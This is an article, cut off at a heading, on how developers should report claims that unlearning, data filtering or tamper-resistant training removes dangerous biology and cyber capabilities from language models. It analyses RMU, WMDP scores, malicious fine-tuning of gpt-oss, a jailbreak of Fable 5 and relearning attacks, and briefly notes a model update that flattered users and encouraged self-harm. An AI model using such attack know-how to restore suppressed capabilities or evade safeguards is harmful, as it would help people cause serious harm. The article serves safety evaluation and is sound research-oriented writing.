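# Reporting norms for safety interventions that claim to remove dangerous capabilities

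## What it means to say a dangerous capability has been removed

A removal claim is a statement that an intervention has taken a dangerous capability out of an AI model, rather than blocked its use. Developers and academic researchers make these claims about large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. The claims mainly concern help with biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. They appear in research papers and in model cards, which developers publish with a model to describe its training, abilities and safety tests. Reporting norms are shared expectations about what an author should test and disclose before making a removal claim.

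It is hard to tell whether a capability has been removed, because a model that declines to answer a question, one that has lost the ability to put the answer into words, and one that never learned the answer can look alike to a user. Researchers call a capability suppressed when a model stops showing it in ordinary use but someone can still bring it out. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research up to mid-2026 and lists as unresolved whether current methods remove knowledge or only stop models from expressing it under ordinary prompting.

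### How developers build and release a model

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input text into output text. Developers set these numbers in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of text across trillions of fragments, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. The model acquires most of its core knowledge, including biology, at this stage. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some of them. Anyone else who has the weights can also fine-tune the model for other purposes.

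With a closed-weight model, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and users only exchange text with the model, though some developers also sell a fine-tuning service. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because nobody can recall the copies.

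Security researchers classify attackers by their level of access. In Shankar and colleagues' scheme, a black-box attacker can only send prompts and read outputs, a gray-box attacker also knows something about the model's design or the safeguard applied to it, and a white-box attacker has full access. They list retraining as a gray-box attack, which is a little odd because retraining requires either the weights or a fine-tuning service. For removal claims, the most important distinction is between people who can only send text and people who can change the weights.

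### Interventions that act on the model

Unlearning is further training meant to make a model lose specific knowledge or abilities. The developer typically assembles a "forget set" of texts on the unwanted subject and a "retain set" on subjects that should survive. The simplest method, gradient ascent, changes the weights so that the model predicts the forget texts worse. Shankar and colleagues conclude that this starts a new path rather than reversing the original training, and that it leaves the underlying representations largely intact. Another well-known method, RMU, works on activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes between input and output. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes RMU as changing the weights so that forget texts produce activations close to a fixed random vector, while retain texts produce roughly the same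 activations as before.

The word "unlearning" in an abstract does not tell readers whether a method was meant to remove a capability, because the term also covers methods that aim only to suppress it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, separates the two by intent. Removal-intended methods change the weights, while suppression-intended methods try only to prevent outputs that reveal the targeted knowledge and may act on the prompt, the hidden states or the output probabilities. The survey considers suppression more pragmatic because full and irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee.

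Data filtering leaves selected material out of the training data so the model never learns from it. This is appealing because knowledge is hard to remove once it is in the weights. However, the developer has to choose the filter before the expensive part of training, and a bad choice may become apparent only at the end of a long run. Casper and colleagues cite one multi-stage filter that used less than 1% of the computing power of the training run that followed, but discarded many harmless documents. They also leave open whether a model can piece together a dangerous capability from innocuous text that no filter would remove.

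Tamper-resistant training aims to make a safeguard survive changes to the model's weights or internal activations. In several methods, the developer simulates an attacker by repeatedly fine-tuning a copy of the model on harmful material, then adjusts the original so that such fine-tuning is less effective. Casper and colleagues point out that these methods train against a narrow class of attacks. They also argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make harmful fine-tuning laborious.

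### Safeguards that block use

Refusal training and external classifiers do not remove knowledge from a model. Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline certain requests. An external classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that checks requests and responses and stops the main model from answering. A person running an open-weight model can leave the classifier off.

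The June 2026 release of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is a clear case of blocking capabilities without removing them, and Anthropic presented it that way. The *System Card* (2026) describes the two as configurations of one model with the same weights. Fable 5 went on general release with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and other subjects. When a classifier fires, the system blocks the request or an older model answers it. Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, went to a small group of vetted partners.

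At launch, Anthropic reported a cybersecurity evaluation in which classifiers, set to block outright, stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on the tasks. Nobody in that evaluation tried to evade the safeguards. The capability was still in the weights, which Fable 5 shares with Mythos 5, the most capable model Anthropic had evaluated on cyber tasks.

Two later events support this. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it, and according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the number of biology requests diverted to another model fell by about 85%. Fable 5 itself needed no new biology training for this. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) both describe the same arrangement for the successors, with a single model under two sets of safeguards.

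Anthropic's wording is mostly careful, but one sentence in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) blurs the difference between removing a capability and blocking access to it. The sentence contrasts Mythos 5's ability to find and exploit software flaws with Fable 5, which "provides no such unique offensive capabilities". The next sentence credits the safeguards. The claim therefore describes the product that users reach, and it would be false of the weights. This matters because Anthropic acknowledges in its system card that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of reaching the unsafeguarded biology capabilities, for instance by stealing the weights.

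### Four claims of rising strength

Suppose a model card contained the invented sentence "We removed hazardous biology knowledge." Its author could mean any of four things.

| Claim | What the sentence would then mean | Attacker it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| The model scores lower on a named test | "Accuracy on this biology test fell from one stated figure to another." | Nobody who is trying hard; an ordinary user asking direct questions |
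| Prompting cannot bring the capability out | "Testers using these methods for this many hours got no hazardous biology help from the model." | Someone who can only send text |
| Restoring the capability by changing the weights costs at least a stated amount | "An attacker with the weights would need at least this much data, computing, money and skill to get performance back to this level." | Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, steals a closed one or misuses a fine-tuning service |
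| The information is not in the model | "The weights hold no more about these subjects than the weights of a model that never learned them." | Anyone, with any access and any method of analysis |

#### A lower score on a named test

The evidence for this claim is a pair of scores, from before and after the intervention, on the same questions under the same conditions. The author also needs the score expected from guessing, and scores on unrelated subjects to show that the intervention did not simply damage the whole model. Others can repeat these tests easily and with few resources. However, the scores cannot distinguish removal from suppression, as the Fable 5 result shows.

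The named test is usually a proxy benchmark, a set of safer questions whose answers are meant to track dangerous knowledge. The best-known is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which consists of expert-written questions. Researchers use proxies because a public list of questions about making a weapon, with a checked answer key, would collect and verify the information that the intervention is supposed to keep from people. The question-writers therefore ask about related knowledge and assume that a model without it also lacks the dangerous knowledge. That assumption can fail if an intervention closely targets the benchmark's subject matter, lowering the score but leaving the dangerous knowledge intact. Xu and colleagues also note that WMDP measures how well a model answers questions about hazardous knowledge, not harmful action.

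Developers privately run tests that are closer to actual dangerous tasks. For Mythos 5, Anthropic had experts in biology and chemistry test the model across the stages of developing a weapon, then published their ratings and general findings but not the content of the tests. Outsiders cannot repeat such a test, so readers have to trust the people who ran it.

#### Resistance to prompting

Here the evidence is a record of failed attempts, and its value depends on who tried, for how long and with what knowledge of the defence. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours in a reward programme without finding a universal jailbreak, a prompting technique that unlocks a whole range of blocked behaviour. It also disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief first period of testing. Those results concern classifiers,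 but a removal claim at this level needs the same kind of record, which likewise cannot cover prompts that nobody tried.

Xu and colleagues propose a strict rule for such cases. The evaluator fixes the thresholds before judging the results. The intervention passes only if the unwanted knowledge stays below its threshold for every route, kind of attack and time included in the evaluation, and the model retains its unrelated abilities. A pass supports a claim of removal only for those routes, attacks and times, and the evaluator may not turn a failure into a pass by dropping the part that failed.

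A prompt can also supply the knowledge a model lacks. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model that knew little about biological threats answered questions about them when the prompt included a text containing the answer, such as a textbook or scientific paper. An author who claims to have removed a dangerous capability should therefore say whether testers could supply documents or connect the model to a search tool.

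#### A stated cost of recovery

When attackers can change the weights, the natural evidence comes from a relearning test, which retrains the treated model to see how quickly the capability returns. The test measures the data, training steps, computing budget and skill needed to reach a stated level of performance. Researchers have not agreed on a unit for this effort, and the choice affects how strong a safeguard sounds. For example, according to Casper and colleagues, an attack of several thousand training steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

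Claiming that a dangerous capability has been removed means claiming that recovering it takes at least a certain amount of effort. No single experiment can establish that minimum, because a better attacker may always come along. A successful attack shows only that recovery takes no more effort than the attacker used. Authors can honestly report the successful attack that took the least effort so far, and how hard people looked for an easier one.

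#### Absence from the model

The standard definition at this level compares the treated model with one never trained on the data to be forgotten. Let *A* be the training procedure, *D* the full training data and *F* the part to forget. Exact unlearning requires the treated weights to have the same probability distribution as *A*(*D* without *F*), the weights that retraining on the remaining data would produce. The definition compares distributions because training is partly random, for example in the order of the data. Xu and colleagues stress that it is not enough for the two models to agree on a finite set of prompts. For hazardous knowledge, Shankar and colleagues regard this kind of "true forgetting" as the minimum meaningful defence, and none of the gradient-based methods they reviewed achieves it.

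Even this definition fits the invented sentence badly, because it concerns a known list of documents, whereas "hazardous biology knowledge" may come from records that nobody has identified. A model retrained without the listed documents could also still infer their contents from the rest of its training data. An author who wants to make the claim needs evidence about the knowledge itself, including what the model's internal states contain.

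*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) explains why a model's outputs are poor evidence that a capability has been removed. Its analysis divides a model into a backbone, which builds internal representations of the text, and a decoder, which turns them into words. Making the decoder insensitive to a subject can remove almost all information about it from the output. But the information in the internal representations depends only on the backbone, and in this analysis it stays above a positive minimum however the decoder changes.

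The fourth claim, that a model lacks the information, does not imply the third, that the capability is hard to restore. A model that was never trained on a subject may still learn it quickly from a modest set of texts. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) makes this point and includes a small experiment on a news-topic classifier attached to a frozen language model. In the experiment, a scale factor weakened the signal that retraining relies on. An attacker could cancel the effect by enlarging each training step to match, so small scales above zero created no intrinsic barrier. At exactly zero there was no signal to amplify and this attack failed, but that result does not extend to attackers who can change the weights in other ways.

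### Whether real-world risk falls

A reader might also take the invented sentence to mean that people are now safer from biological attack. That is a separate claim, because it depends on what an attacker could get elsewhere. The usual term for what a model adds is uplift, which Anthropic explains as information or advice that helps someone cause serious harm and that they could not have got from other sources, such as a search engine.

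How much a safeguard failure matters depends heavily on what other available models can do. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way of prompting Fable 5 past its safeguards so that it identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code demonstrating an exploit. The US government then imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users. When Anthropic tested other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. By this account, the failure gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the method is sound, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks partly on how much they let a user do beyond what widely available tools allow.

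By the same reasoning, even a successful removal does little to hinder an attacker if an equally capable model remains free to download. To show that risk fell, an author would have to compare people using the treated model with people using the untreated one, and both with people using whatever else is available. The Mythos 5 chemical trial had part of this design. According to Anthropic, seven chemists with doctorates worked with the model and three had only the internet. The sample was small, and the trial measured how much the model helps, not how much an intervention reduces that help. The available alternatives also improve over time. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by six to twelve months, so a claim about risk that was true at release can become false within a year even if the treated model stays the same.

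## What developers disclose when they release a model

Someone who wants to check a removal claim usually starts with the model card and any accompanying technical paper. For most of the widely used open-weight models of 2025, those documents contain little that would help. The documents for OpenAI's gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 contain more useful information, but in both cases the published figures support a weaker claim than the wording might suggest.

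### Which safeguards open-weight developers mention

Casper and colleagues read the technical reports and model cards of popular open-weight models and recorded which safeguards the developers mentioned. They selected language models using download figures from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models, as of 15 October 2025. Among organisations that had released a general-purpose language model that year, they took the ten with the most downloads of all time, then chose each one's most downloaded model. Where one document covered several sizes of a model, they counted them as one entry. The ten models include Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. They also read the documents for six image and video generators that earlier research had linked to deepfakes.

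For each of five safeguards, they noted whether the documents contained nothing, one to three sentences, a paragraph, or a whole section or separate paper.

| Safeguard | Language model families that mention it (of 10) | Image and video models that mention it (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing training data for safety | 6 | 2 |
| Tamper-resistant training | 0 | 0 |
| Tests of the model after someone has altered it | 1 | 0 |
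| Staged release, with limited access before the weights become public | 0 | 0 |
| Ways to trace copies and altered versions | 0 | 0 |

Among the language models, only IBM's Granite 3.3 had a section on safety-related data curation. OpenAI, NVIDIA and Microsoft each wrote a paragraph, while Alibaba and Google wrote one to three sentences. The documents for DeepSeek-R1, LG's EXAONE-Deep, LLaDA-8B and Z.AI's GLM-4.5 did not mention it. The count of six out of ten overstates how many developers disclosed filtering their pretraining data, because Casper and colleagues point out that some of the paragraphs concern safety fine-tuning later in training. Only pretraining filtering could support a claim that the model never learned something.

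The survey measures the length of a disclosure, not its quality. A single sentence can give almost no information. For example, Anthropic's card for the closed-weight Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) describes "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". Classification could mean removing hazardous biology or removing spam, so readers can't tell which capability, if any, the filtering was meant to affect.

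A developer may have used a safeguard without writing about it, so Casper and colleagues warn against treating "no mention" as "not implemented". They say the gaps may also exist because developers are not using these techniques or because effective versions do not exist yet. Their count also excludes safeguards outside the model, such as the separate models that Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA had published for screening requests and responses.

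Developers almost never report tampering tests, and this gap seems more telling than the others because a developer whose model had held up well under hostile fine-tuning would have good reason to publish the result. Whatever the explanation, readers cannot credit an open-weight developer with removing a capability when nobody has documented the removal.

The count covers models released by October 2025. It excludes the large open-weight releases of 2026, such as DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3, so it cannot show whether disclosure has improved since. Repeating the count would be easy because the method requires only a download ranking and patient reading.

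### gpt-oss: a filter, and then an attack on the filtered model

OpenAI's gpt-oss, released in August 2025, was the only model in the survey whose developer had published tampering tests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI report the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They argue that developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly estimated harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates measure only the model as released, not one that an attacker has altered.

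In a brief account of the filtering, OpenAI describes the pretraining data as "filtered for harmful data content, especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". It reused the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material that it had built for GPT-4o, a model from the year before, and cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. OpenAI describes what went into training but does not claim in the paper that the resulting model lacked hazardous knowledge. Most of the paper is about how dangerous the model could be made.

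#### How OpenAI attacked its own model

Wallace and colleagues call their method malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one much further. They then did what such an attacker would do, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward.

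One stage of training rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability. For biology, the researchers added specialist questions and practice using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, contest puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to retrieve a hidden string.

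One biology test shows why refusal rates are poor evidence about capability. It consists of long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score about 20%. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but after malicious fine-tuning it scored above the experts. Some of the gain across the biology tests came from new skill, but Wallace and colleagues attribute part of it to the model no longer refusing.

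#### The comparison with o3

The researchers interpreted the scores using the level of capability that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on severe risks, treats as dangerous and calls High. A model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, towards creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged o3, a closed-weight model, to be below High in both biology and cybersecurity. If the altered gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, it was presumably below High as well.

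The altered gpt-oss scored lower than o3 on three of OpenAI's four internal biology tests and one point higher on the fourth, which covers practical know-how. OpenAI compared it with a version of o3 that does not refuse, which is the fair choice. The altered model was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, worked with OpenAI on four more tests, where the altered model did about as well as o3 on average. OpenAI's summary that gpt-oss "underperforms" o3 therefore fits its internal biology tests better than SecureBio's.

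In cybersecurity, the extra training raised scores on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss outperformed o3. The researchers also tested models on five simulated computer networks that required chaining many steps together, and no model solved any of them without hints. Most of the failures happened because the model managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches, and had little to do with hacking.

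Wallace and colleagues also compared the altered model with other open-weight models and concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier. They did not fine-tune the other models in the same way, which they acknowledge understates what an attacker could do with them. The comparison therefore probably overstates the risk of gpt-oss relative to those models.

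#### Why this does not show removal

The study supports the claim that gpt-oss stayed below a stated danger level even after a well-funded attempt to make it dangerous. For deciding whether to release weights, this is arguably more useful to know than whether an intervention removed a capability. But a removal claim is about the difference an intervention made, and a model can stay below the danger level because it was never capable enough to reach it. For example, the altered model also stayed below that level in cybersecurity, although OpenAI aimed its filtering mainly at biology.

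The danger-level claim has its own weaknesses. It depends on OpenAI's earlier judgement of o3 and uses benchmark scores as a proxy for real help to a novice. The attack may also have been too weak. Wallace and colleagues list small training sets and simple tools among their limitations, and they note that more pretraining, for instance on the documents the filter had removed, might have raised the scores further. Readers would most want to see the results of that extra pretraining before believing that a filter had removed a capability.

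#### Whether the filtering did anything

OpenAI tested whether cutting biology data from gpt-oss's training had made the model worse at biology. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that performs about as well on general tests of science and mathematics. They expected o4-mini to do better on biology because OpenAI had not cut its biology data in the same way. They trained o4-mini to stop refusing, using the same data as for gpt-oss, and ran the biology tests on both models. The two performed similarly, and the researchers wrote that the cut "did not have a substantial effect".

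Casper and colleagues cite gpt-oss as a case in which filtering was ineffective, whereas in other experiments it greatly reduced a model's knowledge of dangerous biology. They suspect that the details of the filter matter, but they find the cases hard to compare because model cards often omit how much data the developer removed and how much computing power it used for filtering. When gpt-oss came out, other outside researchers doubted that the filter had removed much of the virology data, because the model did not seem noticeably worse at virology troubleshooting. OpenAI had also reused a year-old filter without describing how well it worked.

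These doubts are reasonable, but the evidence does not prove that the filter was useless. gpt-oss and o4-mini may differ in other ways that hide its effect. OpenAI set out to study the effect of halving the biology datasets, so the comparison is weaker evidence about the filter for hazardous material. Halving also seems a mild intervention, because the same fact tends to appear in many documents, and a model trained on half of them may still learn it.

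Wallace and colleagues suggest, more hopefully, that an attacker may not gain much by giving gpt-oss extra biology text, since such text made so little difference to o4-mini. That may be right, but the attacker would gain little because the model already had most of what the text could teach it, which would count against a claim that the capability had been removed.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the comparison, since it could easily have reported the filter and left out the result.

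### Claude Opus 4.7: an experiment without a reported effect

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, its most powerful model at the time, and held back a general release because of its hacking ability. A week later it released the less capable Claude Opus 4.7 to everyone. In the announcement, Anthropic said that Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities were less advanced than those of Mythos Preview, and added in brackets, "during its training we experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities".

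"Experimented with efforts" describes an attempt and leaves open whether it worked. "Differentially" means the aim was to lower the model's cyber skill relative to its other skills, so that it could remain a good programmer. The announcement gives no figure for the size of any reduction, but the sentence comes directly after the comparison with Mythos Preview and begins with "indeed", which suggests that the experiment partly explains the gap.

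Some journalists reported that Anthropic had reduced capabilities when the company had said only that it experimented with doing so. In ITPro, Bathgate's *'We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities'* (2026) quotes the hedged phrase in its headline but then states that Anthropic had "toned down" the model's cyber uses. The Decoder reported in its text that the company had tried to reduce certain capabilities, but wrote in a subheading that the company "deliberately throttles" them.

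#### What the scores allow

Anthropic published cyber scores in the system card for Opus 4.7. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported the main scores, along with those of its predecessor, Opus 4.6, in his review of the card, *Opus 4.7 Part 1* (2026).

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (capture-the-flag puzzles) | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| CyberGym (reproducing known flaws in real open-source software) | 74% | 73% | 83% |
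| Firefox 147, partial success in attacking the browser | 22.8% | 45.2% | – |
| Firefox 147, full success | 0.8% | 1.2% | 72% |

Opus 4.7 trails Mythos Preview by a wide margin on the browser test, but this is weak evidence that its capabilities were reduced. Mythos Preview is more capable in general, so Opus 4.7 would probably have trailed it anyway.

Anthropic reported notable gains over Opus 4.6 in advanced software engineering, which would be expected to improve hacking ability too. Yet the Cybench score did not change and the CyberGym score fell by a point. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic rated the two models' cyber capabilities as "roughly similar". These results are consistent with a successful differential reduction.

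The other details make that reading less secure. Both models scored close to the maximum on Cybench, which left little room for improvement. On the browser test, partial successes roughly doubled, which is hard to reconcile with a broad loss of skill. The CyberGym result depends on which Opus 4.6 score is used. *Section 3*, an online summary of the cyber chapter in the Mythos Preview card, reports that Opus 4.6 scored 67% on CyberGym and 100% on Cybench. Anthropic had published that card only about a week earlier. Opus 4.7 improved by six points on CyberGym if the baseline is 67%, but got slightly worse if it is 74%. The test conditions presumably changed between the two cards, so readers should compare only scores from the same card.

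Measuring the effect of Anthropic's attempt to reduce Opus 4.7's cyber skill requires an ablation, a comparison with a model trained in the same way but without that attempt. Suppose, for illustration, that this comparison model scored 80% on CyberGym and matched Opus 4.7 on ordinary programming. The attempt would then have lowered Opus 4.7's CyberGym score by seven points, to 73%, without reducing its ordinary programming skill, much as Anthropic intended. If the comparison model also scored 73%, the attempt would have had no effect on that test. The scores in the table fit both cases because neither Opus 4.6 nor Mythos Preview is such a comparison model. Readers can infer only that Opus 4.7 was about as good at these tasks as its predecessor and much worse than Mythos Preview.

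#### Scores with and without safeguards

Anthropic also released Opus 4.7 with classifiers that block prohibited and high-risk cyber requests, and it invited security professionals to apply for access for legitimate work. According to Mowshowitz, approved users can have the high-risk blocks lifted. This programme would have little point if training had removed most of the model's cyber skill, which suggests that Anthropic was relying mainly on blocking.

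Test results can also depend on whether the blocks were on. According to a Chinese translation of the card, 花叔's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card 中文版* (2026), Anthropic's results come from the final model with its safeguards unless otherwise noted. The automated biology tests are a stated exception. Anthropic ran them on several snapshots of the model from different points in training, included a "helpful-only" version without safeguards against harmful requests, and reported the highest score. This is the right way to estimate what a model can do. If a cyber test ran with the blocks on, a low score could reflect the classifiers alone, as in Anthropic's launch test of Fable 5.

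In the card for Opus 4.8, which came out six weeks after Opus 4.7, Anthropic summarised the cyber results with and without safeguards. Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most of the tests, and with them it was comparable. Together, these results show that the safeguards hid the newer model's greater skill. Reporting both results would also help readers assess any claim that a capability has been removed from a model that also has classifiers.

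By July, Anthropic was describing its approach to cyber skill differently. The system card for Claude Opus 5 called the model "not specifically trained for cyber tasks" and attributed any cyber skill it had to general gains in ability. This statement is more modest and clearer than the one about Opus 4.7, because it describes something Anthropic did not do, without making a claim about the result. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5* (2026), says the model is weaker at cyber offence partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training. That may well be true, but confirming it would again require a twin, in this case a model that did get the training.

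### What developers can reasonably keep private

Some details would help attackers more than readers. Someone trying to restore the removed knowledge could use a list of the documents that a filter removed to choose training data. The exact recipe for a successful attack, the specialist data behind it and the altered weights are similarly risky to publish. Wallace and colleagues described malicious fine-tuning only in outline and did not release the altered models. They judged that an outline would help attackers little and that openness about the process was worth that small risk.

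Private test questions are another reasonable exception. Some are hazardous in themselves, and a published question can end up in the training data of later models, which spoils the test. OpenAI guarded against leaked answers in the gpt-oss study. For one of the biology tests, it asked experts with doctorates to write out laboratory procedures they had used that were not available online. In the cybersecurity training, it blocked websites that contained solutions.

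Developers also have legitimate commercial reasons not to disclose their training data and methods. Those reasons have no bearing on whether a model is safe, and a claim is no more credible because the evidence for it is a trade secret.

None of this justifies withholding the summary figures that a removal claim depends on. Someone building a weapon would gain little from the two figures that Casper and colleagues find missing, the amount of data removed and the computing used for filtering. They would also gain little from knowing the filter's error rates on a sample of documents, which version of the model each test used, whether the safeguards were on, or the budget of any attack. OpenAI published its assumed attacker's budget with no obvious harm. STREAM is one proposed standard for what model cards should report about chemical and biological evaluations.

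The untreated twin is harder to ask for because of its cost. If the intervention is a pretraining filter, a twin requires a second pretraining run, which no developer is likely to pay for at the largest scale. A pair of smaller models is a reasonable substitute, and the *Deep Ignorance* project (2025) trained models with and without filtered data for this purpose. An intervention late in training is much cheaper to check, since the developer can test the model just before and after it. Anthropic already saves and tests snapshots during training. If its attempt to reduce Opus 4.7's cyber skill was a separate stage, a before-and-after comparison should have been feasible.

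A developer may have good reasons not to publish that comparison. The method may have been immature, or the details may have revealed ways around it. The developer could still let an outside tester see the results before release and confirm the general finding, or at least say whether it measured an effect.

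## Tests that use benchmark questions and prompts

Academic papers on unlearning usually publish a before-and-after comparison, which Anthropic did not give for Opus 4.7. Since 2024, most have used the same two tests. Accuracy on WMDP, the proxy benchmark for dangerous knowledge, should fall towards 25%, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions. Accuracy on MMLU, a general test covering 57 academic and professional subjects, should stay about the same.

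*Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) states the assumption behind these tests, that an accuracy close to 0.25 "indicates successful unlearning". *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) still treats WMDP accuracy as a sign of whether a model has "truly forgotten" the material. Das and Roy (2026) also used WMDP as their main test of forgetting in *Where, What, and How to Forget*.

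### WMDP and RMU

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, released WMDP in March 2024 together with an unlearning method called CUT. The center's announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*, lists 4,157 questions and says CUT "removes hazardous knowledge". The final version of the accompanying paper, also titled *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), has 3,668 questions and uses Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). *ICCU* (2026) breaks the 3,668 questions down into 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

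RMU starts with two copies of a model, one frozen and one that training will change. The researchers choose a layer ℓ of the network and draw a random vector *u* of length one, which stays the same throughout. For each fragment *t* of a forget text, they penalise the distance between the changing model's activations at layer ℓ and a stretched version of the random vector:

L_forget = average of ‖M_updated(*t*) − *c*·*u*‖²

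The number *c* sets how far to stretch it. For each fragment of a retain text, they penalise any movement away from the frozen copy:

L_retain = average of ‖M_updated(*t*) − M_frozen(*t*)‖²

Training minimises L_forget + α·L_retain, where α sets the importance of preserving everything else. It changes the weights only in layer ℓ and the two layers before it.

When the treated model reads about hazardous biology, its later layers receive oversized, meaningless activations that they have trouble processing. The procedure leaves the weights of those layers unchanged and does not try to locate where the model stores its knowledge.

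The forget texts were cybersecurity documents from GitHub, a code-sharing site, and biology papers that the question-writers had used. The retain texts came from Wikipedia. Li and colleagues did not train on the WMDP questions themselves, because they wanted a method that would generalise from limited samples. They did not try to unlearn chemistry, since they were unsure whether the benefit would justify the damage to general ability.

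| Model | WMDP biology, before and after | WMDP cybersecurity, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

These results were much better than those of the three earlier methods Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr-7B, all of which lowered MMLU accuracy more and WMDP accuracy less. But MMLU averages scores over 57 subjects, which can hide large losses in a few of them. If two subjects each lost 30 points and the rest lost none, the average would fall by only about one point. RMU sharply lowered scores on MMLU's virology and computer security questions, which Li and colleagues reported and described as unlearning too much.

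#### How the paper words its claim

Li and colleagues write in the abstract that RMU "reduces model performance on WMDP", which is what they measured, but in the conclusion they write that it "removes hazardous knowledge". They had run three further checks that might justify the stronger wording.

Li and colleagues first trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the right answer from the model's activations. The probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer, and Li and colleagues concluded that RMU "does not merely mask or hide the information superficially". However, RMU works by swamping the activations, so the probes would also be expected to fail if the knowledge were still in the weights but no longer reached the activations in a readable form.

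Another test used an automated search for prompts that would make Yi-34B answer one question from each of the two subjects. The original model answered within 50 steps, while the treated one still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps and seven hours.

The third check used 122 biology questions withheld from the public benchmark as too sensitive. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is good evidence that the effect extends beyond the published questions, although the private ones had the same multiple-choice format.

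Li and colleagues say that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", since it changes only three layers. This seems the most accurate description in the paper, and it would have been better in the abstract. They also say that retraining attacks fall outside their threat model, because a company that keeps its weights private can apply unlearning just before it serves the model.

### What a score near chance can mean

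Suppose a treated model is tested on 255 questions, about a fifth of the WMDP biology questions, which is the share that Das and Roy set aside for testing. If it answers 28% correctly, the standard error is √(0.28 × 0.72 / 255), or about 2.8 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 22.5% to 33.5%. Because the interval includes 25%, an author could truthfully write that the score is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

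To estimate how much the model still knows, assume that it answers correctly whenever it knows the answer and otherwise picks one of the four options at random. If it knows a share *k* of the answers, its expected score is

*s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, which gives *k* = (*s* − 0.25)/0.75.

A score of 28% then means that the model knows 4% of the answers. At the upper end of the interval, it could know about 11%, or 29 of the 255. Asking all 1,273 biology questions would take little extra effort and lower that upper limit to about 7%.

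By the same formula, Zephyr-7B could still answer about 8% of the biology questions without guessing after RMU, and Mixtral-8x7B about 12%. Das and Roy report a score of 37.8% for their own method on Qwen3-8B, which corresponds to 17%. The 0.9-point margin they give covers only variation between training runs. Using only 255 questions makes the score uncertain by about six points either way.

#### An ignorant model may score above 25%

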